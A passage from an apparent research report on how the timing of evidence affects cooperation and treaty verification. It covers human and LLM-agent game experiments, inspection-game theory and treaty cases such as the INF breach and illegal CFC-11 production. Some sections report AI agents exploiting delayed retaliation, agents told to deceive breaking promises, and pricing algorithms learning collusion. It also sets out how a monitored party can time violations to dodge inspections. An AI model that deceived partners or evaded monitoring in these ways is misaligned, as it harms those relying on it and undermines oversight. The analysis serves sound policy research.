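| Drop that equilibrium requires | 23.5 | 47.0 |

The last row applies to generous tit for tat, a version that randomly forgives some bad signals. People with accurate signals punished somewhat more than they needed to, while people with poor signals punished far too little.

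The average response rates show whether a cheat would gain from this. If mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, someone who always defects against players responding at the 70% group's rates gets about 0.64 per round, while someone who always cooperates gets 0.56. Against players responding at the 90% group's rates, always defecting yields 0.73 and always cooperating yields 0.86. If AI developers behaved similarly, weak evidence would lead them to tolerate breaches more often than to start needless races.

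The studies disagree about how people forgive. Kayaba and colleagues estimate that 60% to 80% of their players used some form of generous tit for tat, reacting at random to the latest signal. In the other two experiments, players seemed to wait for several bad signals before punishing. The disagreement may come partly from which strategies each team tried to fit to the data. Aoyagi and colleagues considered only strategies without deliberate randomness, and Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber included only a few random ones as a check. The distinction matters because waiting for several signals makes the evidence more precise, while reacting at random to a single signal just makes punishment rarer.

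### An experiment on batched reports

In *Cooperative Institutions*, Evdokimov and Rahman (2014) tested whether releasing noisy evidence in batches helps sustain cooperation. They had 248 students at the University of Minnesota play a prisoner's dilemma in which each period lasted 0.15 seconds and a game averaged 700 periods. Each player earned 15 points per period if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 20 and the other player earned nothing.

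The players saw a line that rose or fell by one step each period, but never each other's moves or their own earnings. The line rose with a probability of 75% if both cooperated and 50% otherwise, so a fall was twice as likely after a defection. Some players watched the line live, while others saw it only every 100 periods, or 15 seconds.

In theory, players who respond only to the shared line can average at most 10 points each in equilibrium with live signals, but more than 14.5 with batches. In the experiment, players with live signals and no means of communicating cooperated about 56% of the time and earned 9.9 points per period, almost exactly the theoretical limit. Rather than raising earnings, batching reduced them by about 1.25 points and reduced cooperation by about 10 percentage points. An earlier pilot with 66 people and a slightly different design also found that delay reduced earnings.

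The delay reduced cooperation from the players' first choice, before any of them had seen a signal. Once Evdokimov and Rahman controlled for that choice, the delay no longer had a significant effect. They suggest that people are less willing to trust a partner when they must wait to learn what the partner is like. The models of pooled reports leave out this problem because they assume that players already know each other's strategies.

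Some players could announce how often they would cooperate in the next 100 periods and how they would respond to the line's final position. This communication raised cooperation by 11 percentage points and roughly offset the harm from batching. Players who could communicate but received batched signals earned about as much as players who received live signals but couldn't communicate. The announcements were also informative. On average, players promised to cooperate 63% of the time and did so 69% of the time.

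This is one experiment, with students who waited seconds rather than months, and only three sessions combined batched signals with silence. Its results are consistent with the theory, which claims only that better outcomes are possible. But they weaken the case for quarterly reports on AI developers unless the parties first agree on how to judge a report, because the players did not find a good rule on their own.

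When evidence is exact, theory and experiment agree better. Evdokimov and Rahman cite a 2012 experiment by Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea, in which players saw each other's moves and could change their own almost continuously. The median cooperation rate was above 90%, apparently because retaliation was so fast that defecting gained players little. With the noisy line, lengthening each period from 0.15 seconds to one second made no significant difference, probably because players needed many signals to judge their partner anyway.

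### Pricing algorithms that learn from noisy prices

*Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Emilio Calvano and three co-authors, 2021) placed learning programs in a version of Green and Porter's market. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run profit from each action in each situation and updates the estimates by trial and error. The programs had no instructions to collude and could not communicate.

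Given enough time to learn, the programs still colluded. Low prices, whether caused by cheating or weak demand, triggered price wars that were harsh at first and then faded. Green and Porter had derived this pattern for firms that calculate their best strategy, but these programs learned it by trial and error alone.

The study examined noise rather than delay, and its programs needed long training in a fixed market. Agents based on large language models start with habits learned from human text, and most experiments with them last only tens or hundreds of rounds.

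### Few studies of language models vary delay

Nishimoto and colleagues believed in February 2026 that theirs was the first study of how delay affects cooperation between language-model agents. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, each playing against a copy of itself for 60 seconds, with ten trials at each delay. They told the agents about the delay and asked them only to maximise their own reward. The agents began to exploit slow retaliation when the delay reached five seconds.

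Mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell sharply at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the fall to the temptation to defect, and the recovery to slower retaliation, which leaves less time for a chain of revenge. They reproduced the U shape with a simple program that played tit for tat 80% or 90% of the time and otherwise defected with a probability that rose with the delay.

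The researchers effectively varied a response lag. An agent's new move took effect only after the delay. The other agent learned of it then, but any retaliation took just as long to take effect. With a 20-second delay, a defection and the reply to it take up 40 of the trial's 60 seconds, and they measured cooperation only over the last 20. The recovery at long delays could therefore be partly a result of short trials, so it gives little reason to expect slower responses to help agents that deal with each other for months. The fall at moderate delays is more convincing, because it appeared in both models and agrees with the theory. One agent defected after describing its partner's failure to retaliate as a sign of patience.

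Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, come close to varying delay. They had ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B play six different games for 20 rounds each, and controlled how many of the others' past actions each agent could see. In one part of the study, they kept the total amount of information fixed but provided more of it early or more of it late. None of the differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, the information in this test was never out of date, so the result is only weak evidence about the effects of observation lags.

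The amount of information mattered much more. In a public-goods game, each token that an agent contributed returned half a token to that agent and five to the group in total. The group's total discounted payoff averaged 9,299 when agents saw only an anonymous summary of the previous round, and 5,514 when they could all see each other's past contributions. In theory, better public information cannot make the best equilibrium worse, but these agents seem to have copied the free-riding they saw instead of using the information to deter it.

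### Noise, memory and the chance of another round

Other studies vary noise, memory or the expected length of the game. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma-3-12B play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and reversed 10% of their moves at random. The agents did not know how long the game would last. Each pair played 15 games without messages and 15 with them.

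Without messages, agents told only to maximise their payoff were quick to punish and slow to forgive. In one game, an agent defected in round 6 to test the other's strategy. The two then retaliated out of step, each responding to the other's previous move, and both defected from about round 20 until the end. One misread signal starts a similar cycle between two tit-for-tat players. Across all games with these agents, the chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection was 9% without messages and 22% with them.

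Messages helped because these agents broke only about 1% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 84% for agents that the researchers had told to deceive. In a four-player game with a shared resource, one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 points per round without messages and 7.13 with them. The others could not withhold the resource from that agent alone, so its promises helped it keep exploiting them. Communication between AI agents may therefore be a poor substitute for evidence about which of them broke an agreement.

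Language models can also add noise. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared models' moves in ten-round games with a list of standard strategies. The moves differed from the closest strategy in 7% to 21% of rounds, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano both at about 21%. Some of these differences may reflect strategies not on the list. But if many are errors, even perfect records of agents' actions would produce false alarms about their intentions.

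People in the noisy experiments used their memory of earlier rounds to be more lenient, but a longer memory often makes language models less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in four games of up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of rounds when it could see the last two rounds, but in 21% when it could see the last 80.

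The content of the record appears to matter more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an equally long but cooperative one, cooperation largely recovered. A single defection and the retaliation that followed can stay visible for dozens of rounds and make further retaliation more likely. This is a problem for pooled reports, which require players to overlook a few bad signals in a long record. However, the experiment varied how much the agents remembered, not when the evidence arrived. The ten other combinations also stayed at 95% cooperation or more at every memory length.

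Language models may not cooperate for the reasons the theory gives. In *CoopEval*, the chance of another round had no clear effect on cooperation in repeated games between the same agents, which matches earlier work on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. If an agent ignores that chance, the patience thresholds can show whether it would gain by defecting, but not whether it will defect.

### Do these results come from the prompt?

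Critics object that such experiments measure the effects of the prompt's wording or the model's training data more than strategy. The prisoner's dilemma is among the most written-about games, so a model may repeat what people have written about it. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the instructions heavily influence how a model plays, and gives the example of a prompt that calls defecting a great strategy.

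Less obvious changes to the prompt can also affect cooperation. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) tested four models in the prisoner's dilemma while varying the persona format, the framing of the instructions and the way the prompt presented past rounds. Some persona formats led to significantly different cooperation rates and payoffs. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to whether the prompt presented the game as diplomacy or as a meeting between friends. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports that the language a prompt is written in can change how consistently a model cooperates.

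Ilami and Heydari changed only the part of the prompt that showed the agents' information, so the wording of the instructions cannot account for the fall in public-goods payoffs. Another prompt or model might still reverse the result. They used a single model and present their findings as a regularity in that model's behaviour, not as a general law. The same concern applies to Nishimoto and colleagues, who gave their agents a personality that was highly agreeable, anxious and not very conscientious. They attribute the U shape partly to this agreeableness, which they say often led agents to resume cooperating soon after defecting.

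To test whether forward-looking reasoning increases cooperation, Liu and colleagues trained the model Mistral-7B on examples of such reasoning from a public-goods game. When the model could see 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in all four games tested, including three that were not in the training examples. Memorised answers to one game can't easily explain that result. But 98% of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate in general rather than to think ahead.

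Sensitivity to prompts makes it harder to learn how language models behave in general, but people overseeing real agents need to know about it because every operator writes its own instructions. A model that waits and forgives under one company's prompt may exploit a slow audit under another's, so testing the model without the operator's prompt is not enough.

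## How treaties set the timing of inspections

Students whom researchers gave noisy evidence in batches did not on their own find a good rule for judging it. Governments negotiating a treaty can write rules in advance, including how often inspectors may visit and how long a state may argue before letting them in. The reasoning behind such rules is most explicit for civilian nuclear material.

### From bomb parts to a timetable

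The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It plans its inspections using two estimates defined in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. *Conversion time* is how long the state would need to turn the material into a bomb's metal components, assuming it has already built the necessary plants, tested its methods and made the bomb's other parts. It excludes the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

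The last column of the table gives the IAEA's standard timeliness goals, the longest time that the sudden removal of a significant quantity should go unnoticed.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
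| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA can inspect some facilities less intensively in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. It also watches for *protracted diversion*, in which a state removes small amounts of nuclear material over many months. A single visit might miss this, so inspectors compare a facility's complete accounts from one stocktake to the next. This combines pieces of evidence that would each be too weak alone, as less frequent reporting does with noisy signals.

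### What counts as timely warning

The goals reflect the principle of *timely warning*, which requires evidence of a breach to arrive early enough for others to respond before the violator gets what it wanted. If a breach takes time C to benefit the violator, the observation lag, the wait for a report and the response lag must total less than C.

This deterrence works differently from the kind behind the patience thresholds, where a cheat profits at once and only the threat of later punishment deters it. A state that diverts plutonium gains little until it has a weapon. If others can stop it before then, even a very impatient state has no reason to try. If they can't, deterrence depends on punishment again, and a state with a nuclear weapon is harder to punish.

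The IAEA's goals are loose by this standard. A state might turn plutonium metal into bomb components in ten days, and inspectors who met the one-month goal could discover the loss almost three weeks after that. For irradiated fuel, the goal equals the longest estimated conversion time, which leaves no time to respond. The goals give warning in time only if the state needs much longer than the estimated conversion times, or if its preparations attract attention earlier. Both are plausible, since few states could build and test the rest of a weapon in secret.

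Daley (2026) applies the same test to AI in *Proving the Negative*, arguing that discovering a forbidden training run after somebody has copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

### One visit in four months

Inspectors rarely have enough visits to cover every site every month. In the 1960s, game theorists analysing arms control began to study how best to use a limited number of visits (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995, *Inspection Games*). Melvin Dresher developed an early model, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a general version of it.

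Suppose an inspector can make one visit in four months, and the other party can cheat in at most one of those months. The party gains 1 if it cheats in a month without a visit, loses 1 if it cheats in the month of the visit, and gets 0 if it never cheats. It sees the visit when it happens. If the inspector announced the month in advance, the party would cheat in another month and be certain to gain 1.

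The best random plan comes from working backwards:

- **One month left, visit unused.** The inspector will certainly come, so the party complies and gets 0.
- **Two months left.** Let p be the chance of a visit now. Cheating now is worth (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Waiting is worth p, because a visit now would make the last month safe for cheating. The inspector makes the two equal by choosing p = 1/3, and the party can expect 1/3.
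- **Three months left.** Waiting is now worth p + (1 − p)/3. Setting this equal to 1 − 2p gives p = 1/4, and the party can expect 1/2.
- **Four months left.** The same calculation gives p = 1/5, and the party can expect 3/5.

At the start, the visit has a 20% chance of falling in each of the first three months and a 40% chance in the fourth. The fourth month's chance is higher because a visit then leaves no later month in which the party knows it won't be inspected.

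Random timing cuts the party's expected gain from 1 to 0.6, but it does not stop the cheating. If both sides play as well as they can, the party cheats successfully 72% of the time, gets caught 12% of the time and complies the other 16%. Raising the penalty for getting caught from 1 to 10 cuts the expected gain to 0.21. No penalty cuts the gain to zero, because the party can always wait and hope that the inspector uses the visit early.

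The inspector can do better by publicly committing to the odds of a visit in each month while keeping the date secret. Avenhaus and colleagues call this *inspector leadership*. With the odds above, the party gains nothing by cheating before the visit, and a slightly higher chance of a visit would make complying the better choice. The party then cheats only if the visit comes before the last month, which lowers the chance of a violation from 84% to 60%.

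Von Stengel also shows that the inspector's best odds of inspecting in a given period do not depend on how many times the party intends to cheat or how much each violation is worth. This matters because an inspector does not know what happened between visits. For example, the party might have been stealing nuclear material in small amounts that add up to enough for a bomb.

### Surprise visits when the evidence lasts

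In Dresher's game, the inspector catches a violation only by visiting in the same month. With missing nuclear material, any later visit can reveal the loss, so what matters is how long detection takes. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (Diamond, 1982) gives the best random inspection schedule for this case.

Suppose inspectors make a full stocktake at the end of each year and one surprise visit during it. A violator chooses when to start without knowing when the visit will come, and wants to stay undetected for as long as possible. If the visit always came at mid-year, the violator could start on 1 January or just after the visit and go undetected for six months either way.

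If the inspector chooses the date at random, a violator who postpones the start by a day usually has one day less before detection. But if the visit falls on that day, the violator avoids it and stays undetected until the end of the year. These effects cancel out if the chance of a visit on each day is one divided by the number of days left in the year. That is 1 in 365 on 1 January and 1 in 184 on 1 July. The daily chances add up to 100% by about 19 August, so the surprise visit never comes later than that. A violator who starts by then can expect 134 days before detection, and fewer with a later start.

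Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, give the results for up to three surprise visits, converted here into days.

| Visits before the year-end stocktake | Evenly spaced, known dates | Best random dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 | 134 |
| 2 | 122 | 78 |
| 3 | 91 | 55 |

With several visits, a single random draw sets all the dates, and each visit falls within its own part of the year.

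The advantage of surprise disappears if the violator can see visits and wait for them. With one visit during the year, a violator that starts on 1 January goes undetected until the visit, and one that waits until just after the visit goes undetected for the rest of the year. The average lengths of these two periods add up to a year, so the violator can always choose one that averages at least six months, however the inspector randomises the date. Avenhaus and Krieger show that evenly spaced visits are the inspector's best choice in this case. Surprise therefore works best for checks that the inspected party can't observe, such as remote surveillance.

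Random dates also shorten only the average delay before a breach is detected. A surprise visit in January could leave a breach in February undetected until December. If other parties must learn of a breach within three months, quarterly visits guarantee that they will, even if the dates are public. If the inspector can make only half as many visits, choosing the quarters at random still gives every breach a 50% chance of being detected in time. If the same number of visits followed a published schedule, a violator would know which quarters had no visit.

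### Deadlines in four agreements

Treaty deadlines depend partly on how quickly a breach benefits the violator and how quickly its traces disappear. The table lists the main deadlines in four agreements and their status in late 2026.

| Agreement | Limit on timing | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New START | Up to 18 inspections a year, each with at least 32 hours' notice | Expired in February 2026 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country | In force |
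| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Inspectors arrive within six days of a request | Never entered into force |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | Disputes over access end within 24 days | No longer in operation |

New START, which limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, took effect on 5 February 2011 (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2020). Each side had to declare its missiles, launchers and deployed warheads within 45 days of that date and update the full database every six months (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *New START Fact Sheet*, 2017). Between updates, the two governments notified each other of individual changes, usually within five days.

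New START inspections checked whether the declarations were true. Each side could make up to ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight to other sites, and the inspectors named the site only after they had arrived in the country. This made both the place and the date of an inspection hard to predict. However, both sides could count the visits, so each knew when the other had used up its quota for the year. In Dresher's game, cheating becomes safe at that point. Satellite monitoring partly remedied this under New START because it continued all year.

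New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended participation in the treaty's transparency measures in early 2023 (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*), and the treaty expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By late September, the United States and Russia had no nuclear arms control treaty in effect and had not begun talks on a replacement, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

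The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory. The convention's executive council can block the request only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It may then negotiate over the boundary of the site, but it must give access within 108 hours of the team's arrival. With the minimum notice, a state could therefore have about five days to clean up. To limit what the state can remove, the convention requires it to start recording all vehicles leaving the site no later than 12 hours after the team arrives.

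No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years, even though some members broke the convention during that time. The lack of requests therefore doesn't show that the threat of inspection deterred everyone. Governments may have been unwilling to face the consequences of making a formal accusation, in which case the short deadlines did little to deter anyone.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would require inspectors to reach the country within six days of a request. The executive council would have 96 hours to decide on the inspection, and at least 30 of its 51 members would have to approve it. The deadlines are short because the evidence of an underground test fades. Aftershocks die away, and xenon-133, one of the main radioactive gases released, loses half its remaining activity about every five days. Inspectors could stay for 60 days, with a possible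 extension of 70 more. The treaty cannot take effect until nine more countries ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

**The Iran deal** had a longer timetable. If the IAEA asked to visit an undeclared site, it and Iran had 14 days to settle the matter. If they failed, a joint commission of the parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do, by a vote of at least five of its eight members if necessary. Iran then had three days to comply, which made 24 days in total. This period began only with the formal request for access, after an earlier exchange of questions with no fixed time limit. Supporters argued that uranium leaves traces that Iran could not remove in 24 days. Critics replied that Iran could clear away small-scale work on weapon parts that contain no uranium in much less time. The acceptable delay may therefore depend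 on how quickly the evidence of a breach can be removed.

The Iran deal was unusual in also setting a deadline for responding to alleged violations. UN sanctions would return 30 days after a party formally complained of serious non-compliance, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this procedure in August 2025. The sanctions came back in September, and Iran declared the deal over in October.

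### Why inspections are hard to accept

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom agree to extensive monitoring, even if it would support cooperation, because monitoring that would expose cheating also exposes military secrets.

In their model, one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. Let λ be the chance per period that a secret effort succeeds, and τ the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. The effort costs k per period, and success adds G to the arming state's future payoffs compared with what it would get after being caught. S is the total amount that the two sides save by having an agreement. The state can be trusted to comply if

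**δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλG − k.**

The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating for one period. The left-hand side is the most that the state could expect to lose, since either detection or success would end the agreement. With δ = 0.99, S = 2, G = 10 and k = 0.1, if a secret effort has a 5% chance of succeeding each period, monitoring must have at least a 16% chance of exposing it. If the chance of success is 10%, the chance of exposure must be at least 39%. A state that can arm faster therefore needs closer monitoring, which agrees with the principle of timely warning.

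Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, because inspections may reveal weaknesses that help the monitoring state attack or win an arms race. If they reveal too much, the monitoring state would rather exploit that advantage than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible when the minimum is above the maximum. If inspections did not reveal such weaknesses, some agreement would always be possible in the model, even if the arming state could move quickly and the other could respond only slowly.

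Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use the access to help overthrow it. The obstruction then looked like evidence of hidden weapons and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed how weak its forces were. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspectors.

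The cases also include the Cold War, and the three rivalries together account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure indicates how important the cases are, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

The conflict between verification and secrecy is more severe for some technologies than others. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks which could also learn valuable commercial secrets. Daley takes this comparison from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which is about technologies with both civilian and military uses. The same conflict arose over Iran. In *Is the U.S. about to ‘cheat’ on the Iran nuclear deal?*, Vaynman (2017) pointed out that visiting all of the country's military sites could be very useful for verification,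 but that states also need some protection from observation.

The best reply is that the model is right but the trade-off is not fixed. If inspectors can learn whether a state is complying without learning much else, the maximum rises and an agreement becomes possible. Treaties already allow this to some extent. New START let each side cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state cover sensitive equipment and remove confidential papers before inspectors enter a room. Coe and Vaynman's own account of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles supports this reply, because they find that a deal with inspections became possible once the parties judged the trade-off to be mild.

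Daley calls the ability to separate evidence of compliance from everything else "filterability", and expects it to help only up to a point. Better analysis can extract secrets from data that once seemed harmless, including data the other side stored years earlier. States may respond by sharing less, which leaves more doubt about compliance and gives opponents of an agreement a reason to demand more access. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept, and Daley notes that neither came from seismologists. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

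Others think the main obstacle comes before verification. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the details of verification matter only once rivals are seriously open to a deal. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, says that Russia and China want to overturn the existing order, which makes meaningful agreements with the United States impossible. Coe and Vaynman would answer that hostile aims need not prevent an agreement if the other side would detect cheating at once and respond.

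The end of New START gives some support to both views. Both countries had accepted a working inspection system for years, so the trade-off alone can't explain why they failed to replace the treaty. But when Vladimir Putin announced in 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation, he complained that the West was helping Ukraine to attack Russian strategic air bases while asking to inspect Russia's nuclear sites. The inspection rules had not changed since 2011, but the war had made the same access look much more dangerous to Russia.

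## Treaty violations that were discovered late

Treaty deadlines set out how quickly evidence should arrive, but in the four cases below, roughly four to seventeen years passed between the start of a breach and a public finding or admission. Two of the agreements survived, including the one with the longest delay, and two collapsed.

### A missile tested in two stages

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Its inspections ended in 2001, according to Brookings' *The INF Treaty, Russian Compliance and the U.S. Policy Response*, so after that each side relied mainly on its own intelligence.

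In 2018, the US director of national intelligence gave a detailed account of the Russian breach (Coats, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). Russia probably began secretly developing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s, and was testing it by the end of the decade. The treaty let a country test a missile at otherwise forbidden ranges from a fixed launcher if it planned to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each kind of test could look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range.

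US officials noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, according to press reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. They began telling members of Congress in late 2011 and raised the matter with Russia in 2013. On 28 July 2014 the United States formally notified Russia that it had broken the treaty (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles*, 2014).

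The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggested two possible reasons the finding took six years. Either the intelligence agencies disagreed about what the missile could do, or no test went beyond 500 km until about 2012. If the second is right, the breach was more recent and the US noticed it quickly. Coats's account suggests a third possibility, that the long-range tests looked legal until tests from a mobile launcher followed.

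The finding had little immediate effect. Russia deployed the missile in December 2016, a month after the two sides discussed the dispute in the treaty's commission. A year later the United States announced economic measures against the companies involved and began research on a similar missile. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the US would withdraw, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019.

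Russia has always denied the violation. It acknowledged the missile, the 9M729, only after the US published its designation in late 2017, and then said the missile's longest test flight had covered less than 480 km. It also accused the US of breaking the treaty with armed drones, target missiles for defence tests, and land-based launchers that Russia said could fire cruise missiles (The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, 2018). In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 if the US showed that its launchers in Romania could not fire such missiles. The US refused, partly because looking at a missile does not show how far it can fly.

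Russian officials kept asking how the US had detected the breach. The Americans gave them test coordinates and the names of companies, but fully explaining how they detected it would have helped Russia hide future violations. Secret evidence can convince the government that holds it, but outsiders who can't see it may be left with two conflicting official accounts.

### A banned gas in the atmosphere

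The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, required its members to stop nearly all production of CFC-11 by 2010. Manufacturers had used the gas mainly to make insulating foam. Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019) reports that one company in Shandong province illegally made 1,102 tonnes between November 2011 and October 2012, and that local inspectors discovered this in 2015.

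Global emissions of CFC-11 began to rise in 2013. By 2016 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration were describing the change at conferences, but they were still asking whether air circulation could explain it. Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, and the stratosphere destroys the gas at a rate that varies, so a change in its concentration does not prove that anyone is making more.

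In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues brought together three kinds of evidence in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. The concentration of CFC-11 was falling only half as fast as it had between 2002 and 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a northern source. And CFC-11 levels at an observatory in Hawaii were rising and falling with those of industrial gases from eastern Asia, which they had not done before 2013. The researchers estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, though changes in the atmosphere could account for up to half of the increase. New production was the most likely explanation.

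Finding the culprits then took much less time. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies and their suppliers, and 18 of the 21 that responded admitted using CFC-11. By 25 June 2018, UNEP, the UN's environment agency, was responding to the group's findings. A year after the first paper, Rigby, Park and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the annual increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei (*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, 2019).

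China gives its own account in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). In July 2018 officials demolished two illegal factories, one of them behind a seafood-processing workshop. They inspected 1,172 companies that autumn and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan (about $200,000). Carbon tetrachloride is the main raw material for CFC-11, and in 2019 officials sent inspectors to all 16 plants that produced it as a by-product. This made it harder to supply illegal factories, even those nobody could find.

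The Chinese government accepted that illegal production existed but disputed its scale. Yao Bo, of the China Meteorological Administration, told Caixin that there were too few measuring stations and that the estimate could be off by nearly half. Other sceptics argued that if ten tonnes of use cause one tonne of emissions, 7,000 tonnes of emissions would require 70,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, more than China's whole quota for the legal substitute. Rigby replied that the uncertainty was about 3,000 tonnes in either direction and that a smaller increase could hardly explain the measurements.

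Later evidence supports him on emissions, though it suggests much less hidden production than 70,000 tonnes a year. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, a scientific assessment for the protocol's members, estimate that between 2013 and 2018 new production added at most 112,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 stored in eastern China's foam and equipment. They attribute about 60% of the global increase in emissions to the region, with a wide margin of error. Yao was one of the assessment's authors.

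By 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had returned to their level before 2013. The crackdown probably helped, but some producers may have stopped before the finding became public. Factories usually make another banned gas, CFC-12, alongside CFC-11, and Chipperfield and colleagues report that CFC-12 emissions from eastern China fell suddenly around 2016.

### A weapons programme that nobody could inspect

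Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included on-site verification. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union removed this provision before the convention opened for signature in April 1972. The Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its weapons programme a few months earlier, so the Soviet Union was in breach as soon as the convention took effect in March 1975. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities and a large test site, and could have produced thousands of tonnes of agents within a year of receiving the order.

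The first strong signal of a violation was an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, describe how the news reached the West through an émigré newspaper that October. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site. The Soviet government blamed the outbreak on tainted meat.

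The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence. He doubted the agency's explanation, and in 1989 he told the Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet account. The United States had also weakened its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigators later found to be unsubstantiated. That charge made it easier to dismiss the true accusation against the Soviet Union. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) called the evidence for both accusations "largely discredited".

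In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet weapons institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Bush did not mention these reports when he met Mikhail Gorbachev in Malta that December. The American and British ambassadors protested privately in 1990. Hoffman (2010), drawing on Soviet documents in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, dates the protest to 14 May, while Leitenberg dates it to mid-March. Western leaders and officials had raised the matter as many as 15 times by July 1991, but Gorbachev kept denying that the programme existed.

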